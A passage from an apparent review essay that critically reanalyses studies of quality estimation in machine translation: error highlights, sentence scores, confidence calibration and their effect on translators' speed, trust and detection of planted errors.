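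The finding on quality is partly circular. The correct labels showed where the machine translation needed changing according to the WMT data, and the researchers measured quality by counting the edits it would take to turn the finished text into the reference translation from the same data. Suppose the machine wrote "Wagen" for "car" and the reference has "Auto", which is just as good. An accurate signal colours "Wagen" red, the translator changes it to "Auto", and the measured quality rises although the translation is no better. A translator who sees a less accurate signal may leave "Wagen" alone and score lower, although the word is correct. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that they showed only that hints towards a particular reference produce translations close to it, and that human raters should check the quality.

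The statistics are also doubtful. All eight reported t-tests have the same result, 1.746, and the two analyses of variance, one for time and one for quality, share an F of 2.9223. A t of 1.746 is the 5% significance threshold for a one-sided test with 17 people, so the paper seems to print thresholds instead of results. However, it describes the t-tests as two-sided, for which the threshold would be 2.12. The differences in the ratings are large enough to believe anyway, but a reader can't check the differences in time and quality.

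Half of the segments used plain red and green, and half used shades that were supposed to show how certain the system was. With the two better signals, participants preferred the shades. But the researchers had chosen the simulated shades at random within the red and green ranges, so people can evidently like a display of uncertainty that contains no information about it.

Even a perfect version of this experiment wouldn't give one threshold for everyone, because the formula for D implies that a better editor needs a better signal. Developers also can't compare the 80% with current benchmark results. A second professional annotator would score far below 80% on the measure that Perrella and colleagues used.

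### Error marks filled in for annotators

Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, compared annotators who had help with annotators who didn't, although both groups were rating translations instead of correcting them. The researchers hired 21 professional translators to mark the errors in English–German translations and then score each translation from 0 to 100. A program based on GPT-4 had already marked errors, and the translators could delete, change or add to its marks. The comparison group had rated the same translations without these marks.

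The time per segment fell from 58 seconds to 52, a saving of 10%. The paper gives more prominence to the time per error mark, which fell from 71 seconds to 31. But this is mainly because there were more marks. The final annotations had 1.63 marks per segment, compared with 0.45 without help, and the program had supplied 1.51 per segment before the annotators began. (Dividing 58 seconds by 0.45 marks also gives 129 seconds, not 71, so the paper must have calculated the figures in different ways.)

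Some evidence suggests that many of the extra marks were on real errors that unaided annotators had missed, which would make the marks a benefit. The scores people gave after working with the pre-filled marks agreed better with a separate, more detailed evaluation by professionals. They also agreed better with each other, with a correlation of 0.53 instead of 0.38, but this is weaker evidence because everyone had started from the same marks. However, when the program had marked exactly one error, annotators deleted the mark 28% of the time.

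The program found no errors in about a quarter of the segments, and in 88% of these the annotators added none. Zouhar and colleagues take this as a sign that the program misses few errors. It could equally mean that people don't look hard at segments without marks.

To find out whether the annotators were paying attention, the researchers damaged some of the translations. In one, a sentence about postponing a meeting ended with "the meeting squirrels are never". The program had marked a wrong pronoun elsewhere in that sentence, but not the nonsense. Annotators who started with the program's marks marked the nonsense 71% of the time, compared with 56% for those without help. By this measure, the marks didn't make people careless about the rest of the text. But the aided annotators scored the damaged version lower than the undamaged one only 76% of the time, compared with 86% for the unaided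 ones. Perhaps people already editing marks are more inclined to add one, while people without marks show their disapproval in the score.

The test is easy, so an annotator who notices squirrels in a sentence about a meeting could still overlook an unmarked wrong number. The two groups were also made up of different people, so some of these differences may not be due to the marks.

If the program reliably identifies error-free segments, people could skip them. Zouhar and colleagues calculated that this would save almost 25% of the cost of annotation and change the order of only one pair among the 13 sets of translations they were ranking. The task of detecting error-free segments, which WMT added in 2026, could serve the same purpose. Many missed errors can leave a ranking unchanged if they are spread evenly among the systems, but a single one can mislead a reader who depends on the sentence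 that contains it.

The program's mistakes may not be spread evenly across translation systems, either. GPT-4's translations ranked first both with the program and with the annotators who started from the program's marks. The researchers warn that their method favours systems built on the same language model as the program that marks the errors. An editor who uses the same model to translate and to check would face this problem.

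### Missed errors, false flags and warnings

The experiment by Shenoy and colleagues can't show whether missed errors or false flags do more harm, because lowering the F1 score increased both. There were probably far more false flags than missed errors. If 20 of 100 words are wrong, reversing 15 labels at random creates about 12 false flags and 3 missed errors. The participants' low opinion of the weaker signals may therefore be mostly a reaction to false flags, which are also the mistakes users can see.

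Obvious missed errors can also lower people's opinion of a program. In the experiment by Zouhar and colleagues, annotators kept 84% of the program's marks in the document just before a damaged translation and 73% in the document just after it. Under Meyer's theory, a missed error should reduce trust in unmarked text but not in the marks. The annotators instead seem to have lost some confidence in the program as a whole, much as the students in the experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues did after false alarms.

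*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to separating the two kinds of mistake, although it tests a confidence score instead of flags. A score that is too high resembles a missed error because it reassures people about wrong answers, while one that is too low resembles a false flag. The 126 participants judged whether a photo showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, then saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and could change their own answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

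| Average confidence | Switched to the AI's answer when it was wrong | Did not switch when it was right | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 30% | 83% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 28% | 73% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 41% | 73% | 7.2 points |

Overconfidence made people accept more wrong answers, and underconfidence made them reject more right ones. The rejection rates of 73% and 83% seem to include people who had already given the right answer and so had nothing to switch to. On average, people recognized 65% of these photos without help. If that also holds for the photos the AI got right, then about 8 of the 73 percentage points were real rejections, compared with 18 of the 83. Among people who needed the correct advice, the share who rejected it would then have risen from about a quarter to a half.

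Both kinds of miscalibration lowered participants' accuracy by about five points, nearly half of what they gained from a calibrated AI. The two were about equally harmful because the task counted every wrong answer the same, whatever caused it. In a drug leaflet, errors missed because of an overconfident score would do far more harm than time wasted because of an underconfident one. The experiment also matched only the AI's average confidence to its average accuracy, so it can't show how well people use scores to tell individual right answers from wrong ones.

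Most participants with a miscalibrated AI misjudged its confidence. After ten practice photos without feedback, they had to choose whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. In each group of 42, only 12 people with the underconfident AI and 11 with the overconfident one chose correctly, and guessing would have produced about 14. Doing better would have been hard, because participants hadn't been told which answers were right.

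Li and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 126 new participants. Before the practice photos, participants read a message saying whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. They learned the right answer after each practice photo, and the AI's overall accuracy at the end. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now described it correctly.

Their accuracy hardly improved. With the overconfident AI, people switched to wrong answers 32% of the time instead of 41%, but they also more often failed to switch to right ones, 80% of the time instead of 73%. Their accuracy rose by 8.0 points instead of 7.2, which is not a significant difference. The warning should have made people accept more of the underconfident AI's answers, but it had no significant effect on how often they did. In both groups, people who were warned trusted the AI's answers less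 than people who weren't, although the answers were equally accurate.

In terms of signal detection theory, the warning about overconfidence mainly raised people's cutoff for accepting advice. It couldn't raise their sensitivity, because knowing that the scores are about ten points too high doesn't help anyone find the wrong answers. The warning about underconfidence didn't move the cutoff in the right direction, perhaps because people take any statement that a score is inaccurate to mean that it is unreliable. A developer who knows that the scores are ten points too high could subtract ten before showing them.

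Practice without feedback did little to change how annotators handled pre-filled marks. They kept, deleted and added marks at about the same rate from beginning to end, so they became neither more complacent nor more critical. They did become faster, mostly during the first 15% of their work, but so did annotators without pre-filled marks.

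## Experiments with sentence scores in translation

Zouhar's annotators only had to judge translations, but a translator who receives a machine version of a sentence must first decide whether to correct it or translate the sentence from scratch. Judging the machine version takes time, which is wasted if the version is useless. A score or coloured flag beside each sentence is supposed to speed up this decision.

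### How much time there is to save

Suppose that translating a sentence from scratch takes 60 seconds, while reading and correcting a good machine version takes 25. If the machine version is useless, the translator needs 8 seconds to notice and then translates from scratch, for a total of 68 seconds. With 25 useless versions among 100 sentences, the job takes 3,575 seconds. A perfect flag would save 8 seconds on each useless version, or 200 seconds in all, about 6% of the total. It would save nothing on the good versions, because the translator still has to read those to correct them.

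An imperfect flag can easily slow translators down. A translator who obeys a red flag on a good version spends 60 seconds instead of 25, losing more than four times what a correct red flag saves. Obeying red flags saves time overall only if more than 81% of them are right. If translators tend to start editing a useless version before giving up on it, and so waste 20 seconds instead of 8, that threshold falls to 64%. A translator who reads the machine version before deciding whether to believe the flag avoids the loss but also gives up most of the saving.

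Choosing between editing and retranslating is hardest when both would take about the same time, but then a wrong choice wastes very little time. In these cases a flag can save only the time the translator would have spent deciding.

### Red and green flags

*MT Quality Estimation for Computer-assisted Translation* (Turchi, Negri and Federico, 2015) reports the most direct test. Four professional translators worked on a machine-translated computer manual, from English into Italian, in an ordinary translation tool. A green flag meant that editing a sentence should be faster than translating it from scratch, and a red flag meant that it should be slower. The researchers set the threshold at an HTER of 0.4, or four edits for every ten words of the corrected version, because they had found the break-even point there in earlier experiments.

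Translators differ in what they find worth editing, so the researchers trained a separate QE system for each one, using that person's edits to 542 segments shown without flags. For the test, every translator edited another 847 segments, half with red or green flags and half with a neutral grey flag. The halves varied so that two translators edited each segment with a coloured flag and two with a grey one.

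About three-quarters of the coloured flags were green, and on average 80% of the flags were right. If three-quarters of the machine versions really were good, that is only slightly better than marking every version green, which would have been right 75% of the time. If the wrong flags were evenly divided between the colours, 10 of every 25 red flags were wrong. Red flags would then have been right 60% of the time, which is not often enough to make them worth following, even with the more favourable figures in the example above.

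Translators took an average of 9.6 seconds per word with grey flags and 8.1 with coloured ones, or 16% less time. But a difference this large would turn up about a third of the time even if the colours had no effect (p = 0.33). The researchers then compared times for the same segment with and without colours, and translators were faster with the coloured flag in 51.7% of these pairs (p = 0.039).

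Both results can be true because extreme values affect an average but not a count of wins. The slowest translator averaged 13.8 seconds per word and the fastest 2.3. Translators took more than 30 seconds per word on 48 segments, in some cases probably because they had been interrupted. A five-word segment left open during a ten-minute phone call counts as 120 seconds per word. If about twenty such segments had landed in the grey condition by chance, they would account for the whole difference of 1.5 seconds. With this much noise, comparing averages can't reveal a small effect.

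In the pairwise comparison, Turchi and colleagues adjusted each time for the translator's usual speed, then counted only which time in each pair was shorter. A segment interrupted by a phone call therefore counts as one loss, the same as a segment that took a second longer. This makes a small, consistent advantage easier to detect, but it doesn't show how much time the flags save. The advantage was tiny, about 52 wins to 48 losses. If the adjusted times were normally distributed, that would correspond to a shift of 0.06 standard deviations.

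The p-value of 0.039 is hard to reproduce. The researchers later sorted 1,508 pairs by sentence length, and a sign test that counts 51.7% of them as successes gives a p-value of about 0.19. Matching both coloured times for each segment with both grey ones would give 3,388 pairs and a p-value near 0.05, but those pairs overlap, so they overstate the evidence. The significant result seems to depend on the choice of test.

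Turchi and colleagues also looked for conditions in which the flags helped more. They divided the sentences into three groups by length, then divided each group into ten levels of machine quality. The advantage was significant only for sentences of 6 to 20 words with an HTER above 0.1. It was clearest between 0.2 and 0.5, where the flags saved 0.66 seconds per word. On sentences of more than 20 words, translators were usually slower with the flags unless the machine version was nearly perfect, but this difference was not significant.

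The finding is plausible because the range from 0.2 to 0.5 contains the break-even point of 0.4, around which a translator would hesitate most. But three lengths and ten quality levels make 30 combinations, and one or two of 30 independent tests would be significant by chance. The paper mentions no correction for this.

The accuracy of the flags made surprisingly little difference. When the researchers removed every pair with a wrong flag, the coloured segments won slightly more often, but at most 56% of the time. This figure may be too high, because the researchers judged whether a flag was right by counting the translator's edits. If a translator rewrote a good sentence because it was flagged red, the flag would have counted as correct.

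Green flags might also save time by making translators careless. To check for this, Turchi and colleagues compared the amount of editing and found an average HTER of 23.9% with colours and 24.1% without. They concluded that the translators had made the necessary corrections regardless of colour. However, the average combines both colours, so slightly less editing under green flags and more under red ones could cancel out. The paper reports no ratings of the finished translations, which might have shown whether more errors remained under green flags.

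### The dispute over accurate scores

Parra Escartín, Béchara and Orăsan (2017), in *Questing for quality estimation a user study*, had professional translators work from scratch, correct machine translation without scores, and correct it with scores. They concluded that accurate scores make editing more efficient.

The same three researchers and two others reported similar findings in 2021. In *The Role of Machine Translation Quality Estimation in the Post-Editing Workflow*, Béchara, Orăsan and colleagues describe four professional translators, with 3 to 14 years of experience, working on technical texts from the software company Autodesk. The translators saw coloured "traffic lights" that recommended editing the machine translation or translating from scratch. The colour depended on a predicted fuzzy match score, which measures the similarity of two texts from 0 to 100 and is familiar to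 translators from the databases of earlier translations they use at work. A prediction above 75 meant the machine translation was worth editing.

Translators took an average of 2.9 seconds per word without predictions and 2.4 with them, and predictions saved them 0.4 keystrokes per word, according to a draft quoted in the published peer reviews. The change in time was not significant for two of the four translators. Liu, Dai and Li (2025) say in *Introducing Quality Estimation to Machine Translation Post-editing Workflow* that the study didn't report statistical significance, but the reviews show that the researchers added F-tests during revision. The researchers also withdrew a claim that accurate predictions are "vital" to the translation workflow, after a reviewer objected that it overstated small effects in four people.

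The draft doesn't show that accuracy was what helped. A reviewer remarked that there was almost no difference on average between good and bad predictions. One reason may be that the researchers counted a prediction as good if it was within 10% of the score they later observed, while the translators followed a colour that changed at 75. If the system predicted 90 and the true score was 78, the prediction counted as bad even though the light was correctly green. A prediction of 78 for a true score of 72 counted as good, but the light was wrongly green.

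After revision, Béchara and colleagues still concluded that accurate predictions save time. But the accurate and inaccurate predictions were for different sentences, and a sentence whose quality is easy to predict may also be easy to edit. One reviewer complained that the study accounted for sentence length but not other sources of difficulty. It's also unclear whether the 2017 and 2021 papers report separate experiments, so they shouldn't count as two independent confirmations.

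Teixeira and O'Brien (2017), in *The Impact of MT Quality Estimation on Post-Editing Effort*, found no benefit even from accurate scores. Twenty professionals edited four news texts translated from English into Spanish. They worked without scores, with accurate scores, with inaccurate scores, and with scores based on human judgements. Time, keystrokes and eye movements did not differ significantly between the four conditions. However, translators spent less time and typed less when the displayed score was higher, regardless of the type of score. This is to be expected with accurate scores, since better sentences need less work. If it was also true of the inaccurate scores, some translators may have trusted the number.

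This experiment had twenty translators, five times as many as the traffic-light experiment, and it deliberately varied the accuracy of the scores instead of sorting the sentences afterwards. That should make it the fairer comparison. But the researchers presented it as a conference talk and never published a full paper, so important details of the design are missing. With only twenty people and apparently one text per condition, differences between the texts could also have hidden a gain of 10% or so.

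Béchara and colleagues mention another experiment, by Moorkens and colleagues (2015), that used human judgements in place of a QE system. Six university staff rated 80 machine-translated segments from Wikipedia, and 33 translation students then edited the segments with these ratings on the screen. The ratings had no apparent effect on the students' effort. Moorkens and colleagues apparently compared the students' edits with those of the six staff, who were neither translation students nor professional translators, so this evidence is also weak.

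The evidence that accurate scores help comes from very few translators and from comparisons between different sentences, while the evidence against it is a null result that has been only partly published. Removing wrong flags had a small effect in the Italian experiment, which fits better with the view that accurate scores don't help, at least for speed.

Accuracy may matter more for translators' opinions. The professionals in the Autodesk study liked the quick first impression that the traffic lights gave. But their comments were strongly negative overall, even though most had worked faster. The translators in the 2017 study by Parra Escartín and colleagues were also generally negative.

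### A larger gain among students

Liu and colleagues obtained the most favourable result. In their study, 31 first-year master's students of translation in Guangdong corrected machine translations of short English news texts into Chinese. The students used YiCAT, a commercial translation platform that grades each segment with its own QE system. An A means the translation needs little editing, a B a moderate amount, and a C extensive editing or retranslation. The researchers told the students that the grades could be wrong and to use them critically.

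The students took an average of 1.27 seconds per word without grades and 0.95 with them, a statistically significant reduction of 25% (p = 0.02). Statistical tests showed no sign that the effect depended on the quality of the machine translation or on the students' level of qualification, but only eight students held the higher qualification, so a sizeable difference could have gone unnoticed.

All 31 students did the task first without grades and then, a week later, with them. By the second session, they had more experience with the platform, with correcting machine translation and with this kind of experiment. They had done a practice task beforehand and a warm-up before each session, but they may still have been improving. Zouhar's annotators also got faster early in their work, with or without pre-filled marks. If half of the students had started with the grades, practice would have affected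 both conditions equally.

The texts were different too, because students would remember a text they had already corrected. The researchers matched the two sets for length, readability and machine quality, but two readability formulas gave opposite results for which set was easier. Each set had only about 300 words, so a saving of 0.32 seconds per word comes to roughly a minute and a half per student for the whole task. A little practice or a few easier sentences could produce that.

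The grades probably didn't save translators time in deciding whether to edit or retranslate, because that choice rarely came up. Three other students had rated the machine translations beforehand and judged that only one of 48 segments needed extensive editing or retranslation. If the grades did help, it may have been because, as Liu and colleagues suggest, an A discourages translators from making unnecessary changes to text that is already good. But an A could also discourage them from reading closely, and the study didn't measure the quality of the finished translations.

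The interviews raise further doubts about whether the grades save time. Of the twelve students who volunteered to be interviewed, five thought the grades made them faster. Four thought the grades improved their translations but not necessarily their speed. Two saw no effect because they trusted their own judgement, and one felt the grades had slowed her down because she considered them unreliable. Some students consulted the grade only after editing, to see whether they had overlooked an error, which may well be sensible but adds a step to the work.

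Van Tellingen, Ranka and colleagues (2026) write in *Smarter edits?* that Liu and colleagues used human ratings instead of automatic scores and found gains only on high-quality segments. Neither claim matches the only work by Liu that they cite, the experiment with the 31 students. Those students saw grades from YiCAT's QE system. They never saw the human ratings, which the researchers used to check that the two sets of texts were comparable and to test whether the effect depended on the quality of the machine translation. The gain was similar for medium-quality and high-quality segments. The description is probably a mistake, so there seems to be no second experiment showing that scores help only on good sentences.

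### When a score could save time

The three experiments that report average times all point in the same direction.

| Experiment | Seconds per word without scores | Seconds per word with scores | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turchi and colleagues | 9.6 | 8.1 | 16% |
| Béchara and colleagues | 2.9 | 2.4 | 17% |
| Liu and colleagues | 1.27 | 0.95 | 25% |

These savings are suspiciously large. In the example at the start of this section, a perfect flag saved 6%. To save 17%, it would have to prevent the translator from wasting 28 seconds on every useless version, nearly half the time needed to translate the sentence from scratch. Chance could account for much of the first figure and practice for much of the third. The remaining possibility is that people work faster on sentences with good scores, either because they stop polishing them or because they check them less. Only checking less would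 be harmful, and we can't tell from working times alone which of the two happened.

Béchara and colleagues did compare the finished translations, and those edited with accurate predictions had the highest fuzzy match scores. They took this to mean that faster editing had not lowered quality. But fuzzy match scores measure similarity, so they would barely change if a translation left out a "not", and the comparison is again between different sentences.

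Other reports of faster work don't measure the effect of the score alone. Turchi and colleagues point out that a 10% gain claimed by Huang and colleagues in 2014 came from comparing people who had both machine translation and scores with people who had neither. *IntelliCAT* (2021) also reports that translators worked faster with its editing tool, but the tool shows a sentence score together with marks on suspect words and suggested replacements, so the score may have contributed little.

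The studies disagree about where scores help most. Turchi and colleagues found the benefit on sentences of middling quality and Béchara and colleagues on poor ones, while Liu and colleagues found no difference between medium and good ones. Researchers who look for a favourable condition after finding a small or uncertain overall effect are likely to find one, and it is likely to differ between studies.

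A sentence score is most likely to save time on the original decision when many machine versions are useless, the translator can't see this at a glance, and the warnings are reliable enough to follow without checking. These conditions were more common when most of the experiments took place. The Italian manual came from a phrase-based system, an older type that assembled translations from stored fragments, and about a quarter of the coloured flags on its output were red. The Chinese texts came from a neural system in 2022, and raters found one of 48 segments seriously deficient. If only 2 versions in 100 are useless, the perfect flag in the example saves 0.6% of the working time instead of 6%.

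Quality estimation systems have also improved, and Sarti and colleagues note that current sentence scores correlate well with human judgements. But translators no longer lose the time that better predictions would have saved. They could now save more time by not reading the good sentences at all, which is why some companies use scores to decide which translations can skip human review.

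## Experiments with highlighted words in translation

Unlike a sentence score, highlights point translators to the error within a sentence, so they could save searching time and expose errors that translators would otherwise miss. The two main experiments, *QE4PE* and *Smarter edits?*, found no overall gain in speed or average quality, but in both, translators with highlights fixed more of the planted errors.

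### The design of *QE4PE*

Sarti and colleagues recruited 42 professional translators, half for English–Italian and half for English–Dutch. For each language, three supplied the edits used to create the oracle highlights, twelve did the main task, and six rated the results. The main task covered 51 documents totaling about 6,800 English words, split evenly between biomedical abstracts and social media posts. The machine translations came from NLLB, an openly available model.

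The 24 translators in the main task were split among four conditions, with three people per condition in each language. The first group saw no highlights. The second saw highlights on the words whose probabilities varied most under Monte Carlo dropout, the third saw the errors marked by xCOMET, and the fourth saw the oracle highlights. No translator knew which kind of highlights they had. A highlight disappeared when the translator edited the word, and a button cleared all the highlights in a segment.

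The researchers also used xCOMET to choose the documents, leaving out any in which it marked fewer than 3 errors, more than 20 errors, or more than 30% of the words. This gave everyone something to correct, but excluding these extremes may have made xCOMET's highlights look better than they would in everyday work. Even so, the uncertainty highlights matched the oracle highlights more closely than xCOMET's did. Any two kinds of highlights overlapped by only 15% to 39%, so the groups saw quite different highlights.

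### Speed

None of the three kinds of highlights made translators consistently faster. Translators who had been fast or slow in the preliminary task stayed that way with or without highlights. Almost all of the few Dutch translators who worked at over 300 characters a minute had either no highlights or oracle highlights. That might mean that poor highlights slow fast translators down, but each condition had only one translator from the fast group in each language.

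The result for the oracle highlights is the most discouraging, because developers often assume that highlights will save time once they are accurate enough. Shenoy and colleagues, for instance, proposed a threshold of 80% F1. But even the oracle highlights had an F1 of only 12% to 39%, depending on the language and the type of text, when compared with the edits of translators who hadn't seen them. Translators disagree so much about what needs changing that no set of highlights could come close to 80% for all of them.

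Sarti and colleagues write that highlights made the Italian translators significantly faster, but the table for their statistical model shows positive effects on editing time, which would mean slower work. Slower work is more plausible, since the Italians with highlights also edited more than twice as much text. In either case, the p-values (below 0.001) deserve little trust because the groups compared had only three people each.

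Comparing the types of text is fairer, since every translator edited both. On the usual reading of the model's coefficients, the effect of highlights on editing time was 17% to 29% more favourable for social media posts than for biomedical abstracts. Sarti and colleagues suggest that translators check the terminology when a medical term is highlighted, which takes time even if the term is right. A highlighted phrase in a social media post is more often a matter of style, which a translator can fix at once.

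They also compared each translator's speed in the main task with the same person's speed on the final texts, which had no highlights. Two-thirds of those who had used highlights had been slower with them on biomedical text, by up to a factor of two. The same proportion had been faster with them on social media posts, by up to a factor of three. However, the final texts were different from those in the main task, and the final biomedical text was only two documents with 257 words, so one awkward abstract could have changed the result.

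### Finding errors or prompting edits

Italian translators who saw the oracle highlights changed 37% of the highlighted text. To find out how many of these changes the highlights had prompted, Sarti and colleagues checked the same text in the group that worked without highlights, which had changed 18% of it.

If the two groups would otherwise have edited alike, then translators would have made about half of the changes to highlighted text anyway, and the highlights prompted the other half. The reported ratios allow the same calculation for the text without highlights.

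| Highlights | Highlighted text changed by people who saw the highlights | Same text changed by people who didn't | Other text changed by people who saw the highlights | Same text changed by people who didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, oracle | 37% | 18% | 8% | 3% |
| Italian, uncertainty | 25% | 11% | 11% | 4% |
| Italian, xCOMET | 28% | 14% | 14% | 4% |
| Dutch, oracle | 26% | 28% | 6% | 11% |
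| Dutch, uncertainty | 20% | 22% | 8% | 12% |
| Dutch, xCOMET | 24% | 28% | 7% | 12% |

Every set of highlights included text that needed work. Translators who couldn't see the highlights changed the highlighted text roughly two to six times as often as the rest. But they left between 72% and 89% of the highlighted text unchanged, so most of it seemed acceptable to professionals who read it without highlights.

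Highlights affected Italian and Dutch translators differently. Italian translators with highlights changed 12% to 16% of all the text, compared with 5% for those without. Dutch translators with highlights changed 9% to 11%, compared with 14% for those without. Sarti and colleagues conclude that highlights made the Italians more willing to edit, while the Dutch edited about as much as they would have without highlights but concentrated on the highlighted words. They suggest that culture may partly explain the difference.

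A simpler explanation is that the two groups without highlights happened to include unusual people. The Italians and the Dutch edited similar amounts with highlights, so the contrast comes mainly from the six people who worked without them. Sarti and colleagues also break the figures down by working speed. Each speed group had one person per language without highlights, so these figures show how much each of the six edited. The three Dutch translators without highlights changed 2%, 10% and 19% of the biomedical text and 7%, 18% and 32% of the social media text. Without the heaviest editor, their average across both kinds of text falls to about 9%, and the supposed Dutch decline disappears.

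The Italian increase is harder to dismiss, because all three Italians without highlights edited lightly. But the Italians who saw highlights also changed about three times as much of the unhighlighted text as those who didn't, and highlights can't directly prompt changes elsewhere. Either the highlights made them suspicious of the whole translation, or they already tended to edit more.

The heavy Dutch editor is also enough to explain why the Dutch changed only 6% to 8% of the unhighlighted text, instead of 11% or 12%. Someone who rewrites a third of a text changes many words that no signal would flag, and there were only three people in the group. Editors who relied on the highlights and skimmed the rest would produce the same difference, so the table is not enough to show that the Dutch did this.

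### Errors that remained after editing

The raters marked the errors in 148 randomly chosen segments, both before editing and in all twelve edited versions. These are the average numbers of major errors. (The summary table in the journal version has the labels for major and minor errors the wrong way round.)

| | Before editing | No highlights | Uncertainty | xCOMET | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
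| Italian | 55 | 19 | 42 | 28 | 6 |
| Dutch | 39 | 24 | 18 | 30 | 32 |

The Italian translators with oracle highlights left a third as many major errors as those without highlights. If the highlights were the reason, the Dutch oracle group should have done well too, but it left the most major errors of any Dutch group. The group with uncertainty highlights left the most major errors in Italian and the fewest in Dutch. In Italian, this group changed more than twice as much text as the group without highlights and still left more than twice as many major errors. With three people per group, differences in skill between individual translators could easily explain all of these results.

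The overall scores, from 0 to 100, differed little between the conditions. In most cases, editing improved the translations nearly as much as possible whether or not editors saw highlights, although editors who saw none seemed to do slightly worse on social media posts.

These scores were very unlikely to show a gain on the 13 planted errors. A random sample of 148 of the 325 segments would include about six of them. The researchers also compared median improvements, and rare large changes have little effect on a median.

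### The planted errors in *QE4PE*

Checking the planted errors one by one gave a clearer result. Each condition had six translators and 13 errors, so there were 78 chances to fix an error. Translators without highlights fixed 44%, compared with 60% for those with uncertainty highlights, 60% with xCOMET highlights and 63% with oracle highlights.

Much of the gain came from one document with three corrupted acronyms. None of the six translators without highlights corrected any of them, while translators with highlights corrected between a quarter and a half. These corrections account for about 60% of the improvement with the oracle and uncertainty highlights and about 40% with xCOMET. Translators fixed 57% of the other ten errors without highlights and 65% to 70% with them. Highlights plausibly help with wrong acronyms because a reader who doesn't know the subject has no reason to suspect one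 acronym more than another.

The uncertainty signal flagged every planted error in both languages, probably because the translation model hadn't produced these errors itself. xCOMET flagged only 62%. Yet the translators fixed 60% of the planted errors with either kind of highlight. Since the uncertainty signal had flagged every error, the share of flagged errors that its users caught (f in the formula from the theory section) was only 0.6, far below the 0.9 in that section's examples.

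Translators can miss an error even when it is highlighted. In a clause about "no significant differences" between diagnoses, the experimenters had deleted the "no". Both automatic signals flagged the place in both languages, but only 33% of translators with uncertainty highlights and 50% of those with xCOMET highlights restored the word, compared with 50% of those without highlights. A highlight can only mark words that are there, and the remaining words, "significant differences", correctly translate part of the source, so a translator who checks them may find nothing wrong. Oracle highlights can also miss errors, because they depend on what other translators noticed. The Dutch ones didn't flag this place, so at most one of the three translators who had corrected the text beforehand had changed it.

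The planted errors also provide limited evidence on whether highlights draw attention away from unflagged text. xCOMET missed three of these errors in both languages. Translators without highlights fixed 39% of the three, and translators with xCOMET highlights fixed 36%. On the six that xCOMET flagged in both languages, the share rose from 61% to 78%. So the highlights seem to have helped where they appeared without doing much harm elsewhere. This is consistent with the results of Zouhar and colleagues, whose annotators didn't overlook more nonsense in unmarked text. But with only 18 chances per condition, a moderate loss of attention would have gone unnoticed.

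### A better test of planted errors

Van Tellingen and colleagues avoided the main weakness of *QE4PE* by having every translator work under every condition. Eight experienced professionals each edited eight English–Dutch texts of about 200 words, two per condition. Four texts were news articles and four were biomedical abstracts from *QE4PE*. The researchers rotated the texts so that an easy one wouldn't always fall in the same condition.

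The translators saw no highlights in the first condition and xCOMET's highlights in the second. In the third, a language model called xTower rewrote the translation to correct its errors, and the screen highlighted every word it had changed. The fourth used the same highlights, but the translators could also point at a highlighted word to see xTower's correction and click to insert it.

Neither speed (p = 0.53) nor the quality scores from a single rater (p = 0.65) differed significantly between the conditions. Individuals varied a great deal. One translator became much slower with the highlights from xTower, while another became much faster. With eight translators, the experiment had little chance of detecting a gain of about 10%, which would require about twenty under the assumptions used earlier. The translators also had to clear any leftover highlights from each sentence before moving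 on, which would offset a small saving in time.

Each text contained two planted errors, such as a reversed negation or a serious omission, and the conditions did differ on these errors. The table also shows how useful and accurate the translators rated each kind of help, from 1 to 5.

| | No help | xCOMET highlights | xTower highlights | xTower highlights and corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors fixed | 62.5% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
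| Rated usefulness | – | 2.7 | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| Rated accuracy | – | 2.8 | 3.5 | 3.8 |

The percentages are probably right, but the counts printed beside them are not. Van Tellingen and colleagues list 80, 125, 125 and 121 errors fixed, and mention 128 errors in the text. But 125 out of 128 is 98%, not the reported 90.6%. Eight translators each encountered four planted errors per condition, for a total of 32, and the percentages correspond exactly to 20, 29, 29 and 27 out of 32. The overall rates reported for news (79%) and biomedical texts (83%) also agree with these smaller counts.

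A gap as large as 20 against 29 would arise by chance less than 2% of the time if every error were an independent trial. The errors aren't quite independent, because some translators are more careful than others, but each translator was compared with themselves. The result is therefore stronger evidence than the gain in *QE4PE*, even though it comes from fewer people.

A more serious reservation is that xCOMET had found only 11 of the 16 planted errors and xTower only 10. The researchers highlighted the rest by hand, because they were testing whether people respond to highlights, not how good the programs were. The 90.6% is therefore the share of errors that translators fix when all of them are highlighted. The highlights added by hand may also have stood out. In the xTower conditions, all the ordinary highlights were yellow, for minor errors, but the researchers tagged the added ones as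 major, which the screen showed in orange. If the added highlights kept that colour, translators would have seen yellow marks with an occasional orange one on a planted error.

The detection formula gives an idea of what would have happened without this help. Suppose translators fix 90.6% of flagged errors and 62.5% of unflagged ones, as they did without highlights. With xCOMET's real recall of 11 in 16, they would catch

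D = (11/16) × 0.906 + (5/16) × 0.625 = 0.82

or about 82% of the planted errors. This is an illustration, not a result of the experiment. It assumes that the errors xCOMET missed were no harder to spot than the others, and that the highlights took no attention away from the rest of the text. The second assumption matters little here. If attention to unflagged errors fell by half, D would still be 0.72.

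With ordinary errors, the margin could be much narrower. In the tests by Perrella and colleagues, the same version of xCOMET found 21% of the errors that people had marked. At that recall, D is only 0.68, and the gain disappears if detection of unflagged errors falls from 62.5% to 55%. The real figure for serious errors is probably in between, since many of the errors in those tests were minor or debatable.

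Planted errors were also unusually common in *Smarter edits?*, at one per 100 words compared with one per 520 words in *QE4PE*. Translators have more reason to take highlights seriously when serious errors are that common, which may help to explain why they fixed 91% of flagged errors in *Smarter edits?* but only 60% in *QE4PE*, where the uncertainty signal flagged every planted error. In a manual or contract translated by a good system, such errors could be rarer than in either experiment.

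### Why translators said the highlights didn't help

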